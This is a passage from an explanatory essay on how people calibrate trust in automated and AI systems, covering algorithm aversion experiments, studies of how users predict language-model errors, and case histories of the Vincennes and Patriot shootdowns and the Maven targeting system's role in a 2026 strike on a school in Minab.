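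The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. In three of the four studies that varied what people saw, this difference remained statistically significant among participants who had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

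Distrust only partly explains why people rejected the model. Judging from the average bonuses in the first study, the model came within five percentiles of the correct answer about 18% of the time, and participants about 14%. People with no experience of either guessed 47% for the model and 37% for themselves, while those who had seen both guessed 37% and 32%. Watching the model err had made people's beliefs about it more accurate, and on average they still rated it slightly above themselves, but most of them bet on the human. Across the five studies, most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human. Apparently, a machine has to look clearly better before most people will let it make the whole decision.

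Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, got what looks like the opposite result. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged earlier participants' guesses. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved:

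weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Logg and colleagues found that people moved their estimates further towards advice labelled as an algorithm's than towards the same advice labelled as other people's. In one task, participants moved on average 45% of the way from their own guess to the advice under the algorithm label, and 30% under the human label. A 45% move would take someone who guessed 183 pounds and was advised 163 to 174. The algorithm label also had this effect when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (38% against 26%). The 119 researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected, on average, that people would favour the human advice.

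Most of the conflict comes from whether participants had seen the algorithm perform. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, they learned nothing about its past accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups had not seen the model perform either, and they too preferred it or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without any feedback, 66% of participants chose the model over their own forecast and 88% chose it over another participant's, so the alternative on offer also matters. But people's attachment to their own judgement cannot be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model make errors also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger's forecast.

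The two teams also measured different things. A person who moves 45% of the way towards a piece of advice is using it, but she might reject it entirely if she had to choose between it and her own guess. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People can also prefer algorithms to human advisers and still rely on algorithms too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm drew on 314 people's guesses, while the human adviser was one person from the same pool. By the researchers' reckoning, participants should have given the algorithm a weight of 1 and the person a weight of 0.5. Participants gave them 0.34 and 0.24, so they weighted the algorithm more heavily than the person but fell further short of the weight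 it should have had.

Information about performance can change whether people prefer a human or an AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, found that patients preferred the human when the human and the AI had equal records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew that it outperformed the human. This was a reanalysis of data that other researchers had presented as showing that patients always prefer a human. In the preliminary findings of *In Praise of Computation* (2025), people divided about equally between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, a significant number moved towards it, and a significant number did not move.

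The conditions that produce appreciation and aversion can easily occur in the same organisation. A manager buying a system compares it with her staff's judgement and may never see it make a mistake, while the staff compare it with their own judgement and see its mistakes every week. The manager may then put their reluctance down to stubbornness when they simply have different evidence from hers. Expertise could widen the gap. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. That comparison rests on only three forecasts, one of which depended on a cyber sanction that governments imposed two days before the deadline.

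### From hard tasks to easy ones

A buyer or user who has seen a system handle some cases has to guess how it will handle others. With people, this is usually easy, because someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add two numbers. *Human Learning about AI*, by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), tests whether people make the same inference about machines, using 414 school mathematics problems from an international test. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of August 2023) solved 82% of them and the average person 67%. ChatGPT failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people.

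Dreyfuss and Raux paid 911 participants for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's success on individual problems. The average prediction was 80%, very close to ChatGPT's actual success rate, but only because participants trusted it too much on problems that people find easy and too little on those that people find hard, and these errors offset each other. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Their confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points for every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem. Among 222 participants who predicted a human's performance, the corresponding drop was about 6.5 points.

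People's confidence also rose more after a correct answer to a hard problem than to an easy one, and fell more after a mistake on an easy problem than on a hard one. This makes sense if a single underlying ability determines performance, because then only a weak candidate fails easy questions. ChatGPT's performance did not follow this pattern, and its mistakes on easy problems were no more informative about it than its mistakes on hard ones.

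People who think in terms of a single ability should also tend to use a machine for everything or for nothing. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux created an easy set of problems, on which people succeeded 78% of the time, and a hard set, on which people succeeded 23% of the time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. Participants decided 60 times whether a person or the AI should attempt a problem, and saw the result each time. They then made a final choice for ten problems of each kind. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants used it for both sets. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box", 15% did so, and the share who divided the work correctly rose from 55% to 73%.

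The groups were small (59 and 58 people), and the mistake did little harm in this case. Using the AI for all 20 problems would give about 13.2 correct answers, compared with 14.4 if the work were divided correctly and only 10.1 if people did all of it. The harm would be much greater if the easy cases were also the dangerous ones.

In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but half the parents saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger mistakes. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second asked for a link to the chatbot. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) then used it, so the evidence about actual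 use is limited.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) report a larger study of how a person who has seen a model answer one question forms a belief about how it will answer another. They call this the "human generalization function". Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get a question right, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. This model predicted a revision in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

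These beliefs can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first soon discover its limits and give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. Users of the second see it solve advanced problems and trust it with all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

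Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's answers. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight (0.569) when a wrong answer counted as much as a missed opportunity, and lowest (0.379) when a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on it. They conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. The evidence for GPT-4's last place is weaker than it sounds, because even the best model scored only 0.392 at the 99% setting. The score at that setting depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, and it doesn't reward GPT-4 for getting fewer of them wrong. A better-supported finding is that people would have given each model a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering questions that it failed. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and today's models fail far fewer such questions, but users still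 have to guess which ones.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected people to rely less on an AI tool after it failed at easy tasks than after it failed at hard ones, but their experiment did not confirm this. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures among either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, easy failures reduced participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than hard failures did.

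The amount of evidence may explain the difference from Dreyfuss and Raux's result. Their participants saw a single answer before revising a prediction, whereas those in the diagram study saw ten results in order of difficulty and then a summary of the error rate. People who know how often a tool fails may have less need to read meaning into each failure. Participants in the diagram study still made little use of the error rate. A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to do as well for her would have bid 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool, but a drop of only 6 cents is a good example of what Lee and See call poor resolution.

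### Where human and machine vision fail

If a vision system failed on the same images as people do, its users could predict its failures from their own experience. Researchers test for this by checking whether a person and a system make mistakes on the same images more often than chance would produce. Suppose both are right on 90% of images. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. The usual measure, called error consistency, subtracts this expected rate from the observed one and rescales the result:

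error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Error consistency is 0 if two systems' errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that the image-recognition networks of the time were highly consistent with one another but barely more consistent with people than chance. A follow-up in 2021 found that networks trained on far more images came closer to people, though a substantial gap remained.

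More recent models can answer questions about images, but they have made some errors that people would find strange. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count features such as the stripes. The models averaged about 17% correct and often gave the number for the familiar version. A person might miss the extra stripe at a glance but would probably find it when asked to count. Models have improved quickly since early 2025, so that figure is not a reliable measure of current systems.

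Unfamiliar errors can be an advantage. In the example above, a person and a system with unrelated errors are both wrong on only 1% of images, while a pair that failed on the same images would both be wrong on 10%. A system that fails differently from a person is therefore a better check on that person's judgement, but the person must be able to tell which of them is right, and that can be difficult. In *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025), people reviewed an AI's answers to questions about the physical world. They often assumed that wrong answers were right, and when they disagreed with the AI they sometimes doubted their own judgement or found reasons why it might be correct. They thought of the AI as free from distraction and able to process vast amounts of information.

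Similar problems arise outside vision. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. Their predictions were closer to people's choices than to the model's. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as having "pockets" of competence and "holes" of high error, which users cannot easily locate. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) calls human intuitions about how AI generalises "dramatically off the mark". That is a general argument rather than a measurement, and the diagram study suggests that people can cope with an odd pattern of errors if they see enough of it.

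### What drivers think a car can detect

Drivers often judge what a system can do from little more than its brand name and a few uneventful journeys. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed about 2,000 US drivers on five systems that steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. The drivers heard each system's name but not its maker's. For Tesla's Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others, such as Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist. Six per cent thought it would be safe to take a nap while using Autopilot.

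The name may not be the only cause. Autopilot was by far the most famous of the five, and many respondents would have known its reputation or seen videos of people using it. The survey also asked what drivers could safely do, which is only indirect evidence of what they thought the car could see. A 2018 survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked owners more directly. Nearly 80% of those with blind-spot monitoring did not know its limits or wrongly believed that it could do things such as reliably detect cyclists, pedestrians and vehicles passing at high speed. Unlike most participants in the experiments above, these people owned and had driven with the technology.

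Such beliefs would get worse if people assumed that a machine that can do a hard task can also do an easy one. A learner driver needs some practice to hold a lane through a long motorway bend, but none to notice a lorry stopped across the road. A driver who has watched a car manage the bend may well assume that the car will also detect the lorry.

### Individuals and organisations

Most participants in these experiments worked alone, for bonuses of a few dollars at most, and nobody could sue or discipline them for a bad decision. Radiologists and intelligence analysts have more to lose. It is unclear whether fear of blame would make them check the system's advice more carefully, or follow it because a mistake is easier to defend when approved software recommended it.

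Colleagues change the evidence a person has about an aid's reliability. Suppose 20 people each handle 50 cases a week with an aid that errs once in 100 cases. Each would see an error about once a fortnight, but together they would see ten a week. If they talk about the errors but not about the 990 cases that went well, the aid will seem much worse than it is. If they record both the errors and the successes, they can learn more about its reliability in a month than one of them could in a year. None of these experiments gave participants colleagues to share such a record with, or a procedure that required them to keep one.

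## Naval and army air defence: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Air defence crews work in teams and follow written procedures. The US navy's Aegis system and the US army's Patriot system track aircraft and missiles on radar and guide interceptor missiles towards them. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had accurate data from Aegis but acted on mistaken reports from one another and shot down an Iranian airliner with some 290 people on board. In 2003 Patriot crews acted on wrong classifications by their system and shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen.

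### What Aegis displayed and what the crew believed

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes later. The captain had known of a possible threat for only three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's accounts with the ship's data tapes in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

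| | Data on the tapes | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 383 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100 as well as Mode III |
| Position | Inside its air corridor, about three miles from the centre line | Veering off its route to attack |

The identification signals come from a transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. Civilian aircraft answer in Mode III. Mode II is military, and the crew associated Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator who saw that code had selected the airliner as it took off. As the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, his equipment kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. The operator announced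 an F-14, although Aegis never linked the Mode II signal to the airliner.

The Vincennes crew missed two chances to recognise that the aircraft was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the flight timetable. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and Flight 655 was late. Another officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the engagement continued.

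When the aircraft came within about 15 miles, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, which appeared only on a small readout at each console. The captain's main adviser on air defence had a readout in front of him but passed on the false reports without checking it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he thought reliable. Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer, under stress and convinced that he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted what he saw. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had confused the range and altitude figures.

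The American military investigated itself and cleared the crew of negligence. Its findings about the data are more credible than that verdict because they contradicted both the crew and the Pentagon. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had at first said that the plane was diving and outside its usual corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

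### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

The U.S. Department of Defense investigation supports the claim in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing after take-off, but not the claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian. The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner, but military aircraft can send Mode III too, and Fogarty called it the least reliable of the signals. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify an aircraft's type and that people still had to judge this.

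The crew assigned the labels on the track. One operator first entered it as "unknown assumed enemy", as a standing order required for every aircraft coming from Iran. Another then tagged it as an F-14 on the large screens. The captain therefore saw his crew's mistaken label alongside accurate radar data.

It is uncertain whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, believed the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this because an unidentified aircraft would still have been closing on a ship in combat without answering warnings. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and some of his crew took it for a commercial flight. But the *Sides* was not in the gunfight,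 and the aircraft was not heading for it.

The investigation contains little evidence that anyone doubted Aegis, although the case looks like undertrust. The adviser's disuse of an accurate readout came from trust in his colleagues, not distrust of Aegis. Aegis's reputation may even have contributed to the mistake. The task force commander had no usable live data link, and he agreed to the engagement partly because he had confidence in the captain and in Aegis. But the report he received that the aircraft was an F-14 reflected the crew's belief, which Aegis's data did not establish.

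### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, or in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq it classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a battery shot the aircraft down. Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before any launch, but left the system itself in automatic mode.

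John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

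Patriot operators had little to check a classification against. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot displays its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode IV, the coded signal meant to identify friendly aircraft, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links to other radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

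They also had little time, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Most of a shift passes with nothing to engage, and the general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The low base rate of enemy missiles made matters worse. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or about one flight in 20,500. Because American units made only 11 engagements in all, those two were 18% of the total. For that share to fall to 1% with nine real missiles, Patriot would have had to shoot down no more than about one flight in 450,000. The board rightly judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", but a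 crew would have been wrong to take this as evidence of how well the system told missiles from aircraft.

### How the army came to trust Patriot

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s army system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a commander facing nuclear attack will accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and allied jets. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, its official guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

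That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no disaster, and the army came home very pleased with Patriot. Scientists disputed how many Scuds it had stopped. The army still took its record against missiles as a reason to trust the system in general, and went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

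In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the findings never reached operator training or tactical procedures. Like the cadets who read that their adviser was well tested, the crews knew the system's reputation but not its error rate. The army's investigators criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and an organisational culture of "trusting the system without question". *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that, according to an army briefing, operators' skills in tracking aircraft had deteriorated because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

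Hawley has a stake in this account because he had warned the army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, and the shootdowns proved him right. He admits that his field can predict what kinds of error people will make with automation much better than how many they will make or when, which makes a warning like his hard to disprove. But the Defense Science Board independently reached much the same view. It concluded that the operating procedure was largely automatic, that the army had trained operators to trust the software, and that neither suited airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

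### Army and navy practice compared

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis to show how an organisation can build a bias into its procedures. Both systems let a crew identify tracks by hand, leave identification to the software, have the software pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire by itself unless someone intervenes. The Army and the Navy chose differently among these options.

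| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | A 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favoured decisions by the crew |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment might malfunction |
| People's part | Mostly to supervise, and stop a launch if necessary | Several qualified sailors worked on identifying a track, even in an automatic mode |

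Even a Patriot operator who distrusted the software would have worked under a default that let it fire, and would have had little practice in questioning it. This kind of organisational trust also helps explain why semi-automatic operation may be a weak safeguard, since an untrained operator who approves whatever the screen recommends is not checking it. Kahn and her co-authors report that in some of the 2003 incidents an operator confirmed a wrong classification in semi-automatic mode. If Hawley's account is right, this cannot have happened with the F/A-18, but it may have happened with the Tornado.

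The comparison is weaker as an explanation of the *Vincennes*. The navy manual dates from three years after the shootdown, so it can't establish what the crew had learned by 1988. The manual's scepticism about equipment also did not make sailors slower to fire. It advised them that they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the right signal did not come back. An organisation can distrust its sensors and still be quick to shoot, depending on what it tells people to do when they are unsure.

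The army relied more on automation than the navy partly because of the threat it faced. Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave almost no time for deliberation, while the *Vincennes* tracked a subsonic aircraft for several minutes. The army's mistake was to rely on automation also for telling missiles from friendly aircraft, a task at which Patriot was much less reliable.

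### What changed afterwards

The U.S. Department of Defense investigation of the *Vincennes* shootdown made recommendations about the equipment as well as the people. Fogarty wanted the navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the signal query follow whichever aircraft an operator had selected. He also proposed exercises with some target drones imitating airliners. Crist undertook to correct the order that had labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. These measures address the actual errors better than a general instruction to trust Aegis more, because the altitude reading would still have been somewhere the captain was not looking.

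The first response to the Patriot shootdowns was close to disuse of the system. After the F/A-18 was shot down, Hawley writes, the air force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

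More lasting changes followed in December 2004, when the U.S. Army announced modifications to hardware, software and tactics. It added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch, and instructors began teaching operators to question the system's classifications and showing them incidents like those of 2003. Hawley considers the most important change to be the army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But as of 2017 training was not substantially longer, routine reassignments still moved people on before they became expert, and similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Such tests are informative only if they resemble the battlefield. In 2005 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, noted that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

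### What a few disasters can establish

Researchers study these cases because they ended badly, which makes it hard to infer causes from them. Rote training and trust in the software preceded the two Patriot shootdowns, but they also preceded the nine missile engagements, at least eight of which succeeded. To learn whether more sceptical crews would do better, researchers would need to know how often operators stopped wrong engagements, stopped right ones, and rightly let the system run, but armed forces seldom investigate uneventful shifts.

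The technology has also changed. Aegis and Patriot applied rules that engineers and crews had written, such as one on the *Vincennes* that labelled certain tracks as assumed enemies if they flew at 1,150 knots or more. People can read such a rule and see which aircraft it will catch, but they usually can't do this with software that learns from examples, including the kind that now supports military targeting. Organisational failures depend less on the type of software, since an army can leave test results out of its soldiers' training with either kind.

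The evidence for teaching crews where a system tends to fail is stronger than the evidence for giving them a veto over everything it does. Suppose closer checking in 2003 had prevented both shootdowns but delayed the response to one of the nine ballistic missiles until it was too late. Three airmen would have lived, but the missile might have hit a camp with hundreds of soldiers in it. Hawley criticises the automatic mode but thinks it is necessary against a mass missile attack, when operators who intervene too much could leave the system unable to keep up.

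## The Maven targeting system and the strike on a school in Minab

Project Maven, which began in 2017, is the US military's main programme for finding targets with artificial intelligence. Its software learns from examples, whereas Aegis and Patriot followed rules that people had written. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of a Maven system. That morning missiles also hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

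### Computer vision and the Maven Smart System

The name Maven covers two kinds of software. The first is computer vision, which detects objects such as people and vehicles in images and video. Shabibi (2026) explains in *Maven's dawn* that contractors trained the algorithms on vast amounts of footage from drones and other sensors, and that the military then applied them to live footage from war zones.

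The second is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers use it. The system collects data from satellites and other sensors, runs computer vision on the images and highlights the ones that analysts should look at. Analysts then use the same software to send proposed targets to the commander who approves them and the unit that fires. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that the system can suggest targets and help rank them, and that it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

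The Smart System can pass on a wrong target even when its computer vision makes no mistake, because many of its targets come from databases that people filled in years earlier. Testing the computer vision on thousands of labelled images would show whether it mistakes lorries for missile launchers, but would not detect wrong entries in those databases.

The public figures on Maven's reliability all measure how accurately it identifies objects. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 that put this accuracy at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The earliest models at times scored under 10% in new terrain, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme. All these figures are old, and computer vision has improved a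 great deal since. They also don't measure the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, because people review what the software detects.

Even a detector that is less accurate than an analyst can be useful if it scans footage that no analyst has time to watch. Maven did this in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on his compound. As Shabibi recounts, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

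If Barakat's account is right, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the mistake was to treat it as hostile. The detection could not show who was inside, and a commander in the middle of a raid had little time to find out.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ran from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had the support of more than 2,000 staff. Many in the US military regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in the military's history. Army leaders then hoped the system would help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss.

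Confidence then spread. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised an "AI-first" strategy. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a figure of 1,000 targets for the first day of the Iran war. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) notes the news in early April that the Pentagon was making the Smart System a formal "program of record". This status gives a system a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans and budgets. At that point, five weeks after the strike on the school, the Pentagon had not published any findings about it.

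All of these numbers measure how much work an organisation gets through, and none is an error rate. The exercise result shows that the software saves a great deal of labour, but the organisers know what every target on a practice range is, whereas a real target list includes buildings whose use has changed since somebody last checked.

Speed also multiplies errors. A targeting process that is wrong 1% of the time makes, on average, one mistake every ten days if it handles ten targets a day, and ten mistakes a day if it handles 1,000. At the higher speed, it would have to be 99.99% accurate to make only one mistake every ten days.

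A commander can use the analysts freed up by the software to check the same number of targets more carefully, or to go after far more targets. The army hopes to make 1,000 decisions an hour, which suggests the second. Somebody would still have to check those targets. Probasco doesn't say that the same 20 people would make all the decisions, but if they did, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

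The first-day figure is even weaker evidence about the AI than the exercise is. Albergotti's sources told him that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of Iranian targets that analysts have compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Many of the 1,000 sites were probably on the list long before Maven existed, so the figure can't show how well software identifies targets quickly. The White House said that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, while news organisations published visual evidence of destroyed civilian buildings.

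The pace did not win the war either. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The case for the system

The military has good reasons to want software like this. Without it, according to Probasco, staff collect data, request permission and match weapons to targets by hand, and they can make mistakes at each step. A commander who can see friendly forces and proposed targets on one map is less likely to confuse them. Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, that its technology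 is critical to protecting civilians.

The exercises also produced the kind of feedback that helps people match their trust to a system's reliability. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and the developers worked with them to improve it. The software was developed and tested in 90-day cycles, and few organisations that buy AI learn about its weaknesses that quickly.

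The soldiers could see the algorithm getting worse because they knew what it should have found. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the 18th Airborne and later led Central Command, judged its progress by how efficient targeting was. This was a sensible way to manage software developers, since it left them free to change direction, but it would not have shown him how often the wrong building was approved as a target.

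### What happened in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) reported that the site had originally been part of the Guards' base, although it is unclear exactly when the school opened. By the time of the strike, the school had its own entrance and new walls, which were visible in satellite images.

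American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Airwars (2026) records at least two missiles hitting the school and a pharmacy next to it.

Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. Airwars gives at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor gives 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, and the Arms Control Association gives over 170 deaths, mostly of students. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*.

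The missiles were almost certainly American. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that accurate guided weapons had hit the school, which rules out a stray missile. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. Investigators located a video of a Tomahawk striking the neighbouring naval base on the same day, experts judged that fragments matched the weapon, and the US is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump has suggested, without offering evidence, that images of the fragments could be "AI generated". As of June the US had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, but it had said the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

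### What officials told reporters

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so accounts of how the school became a target rely mainly on anonymous officials. A preliminary investigation found that the US was responsible and that the strike was a targeting error. Just Security attributes the error to outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also describes a probable intelligence error on the target list.

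Later reports say that parts of the military had reason to doubt the data. According to The Decoder, a technology news outlet, the military missed a note saying that the site was a school. Its account, based on a Los Angeles Times report, also describes flaws in the databases overseen by the DIA and a delay in moving from an old database to its replacement. The agency did not directly address the flaws or the delay when reporters asked about them.

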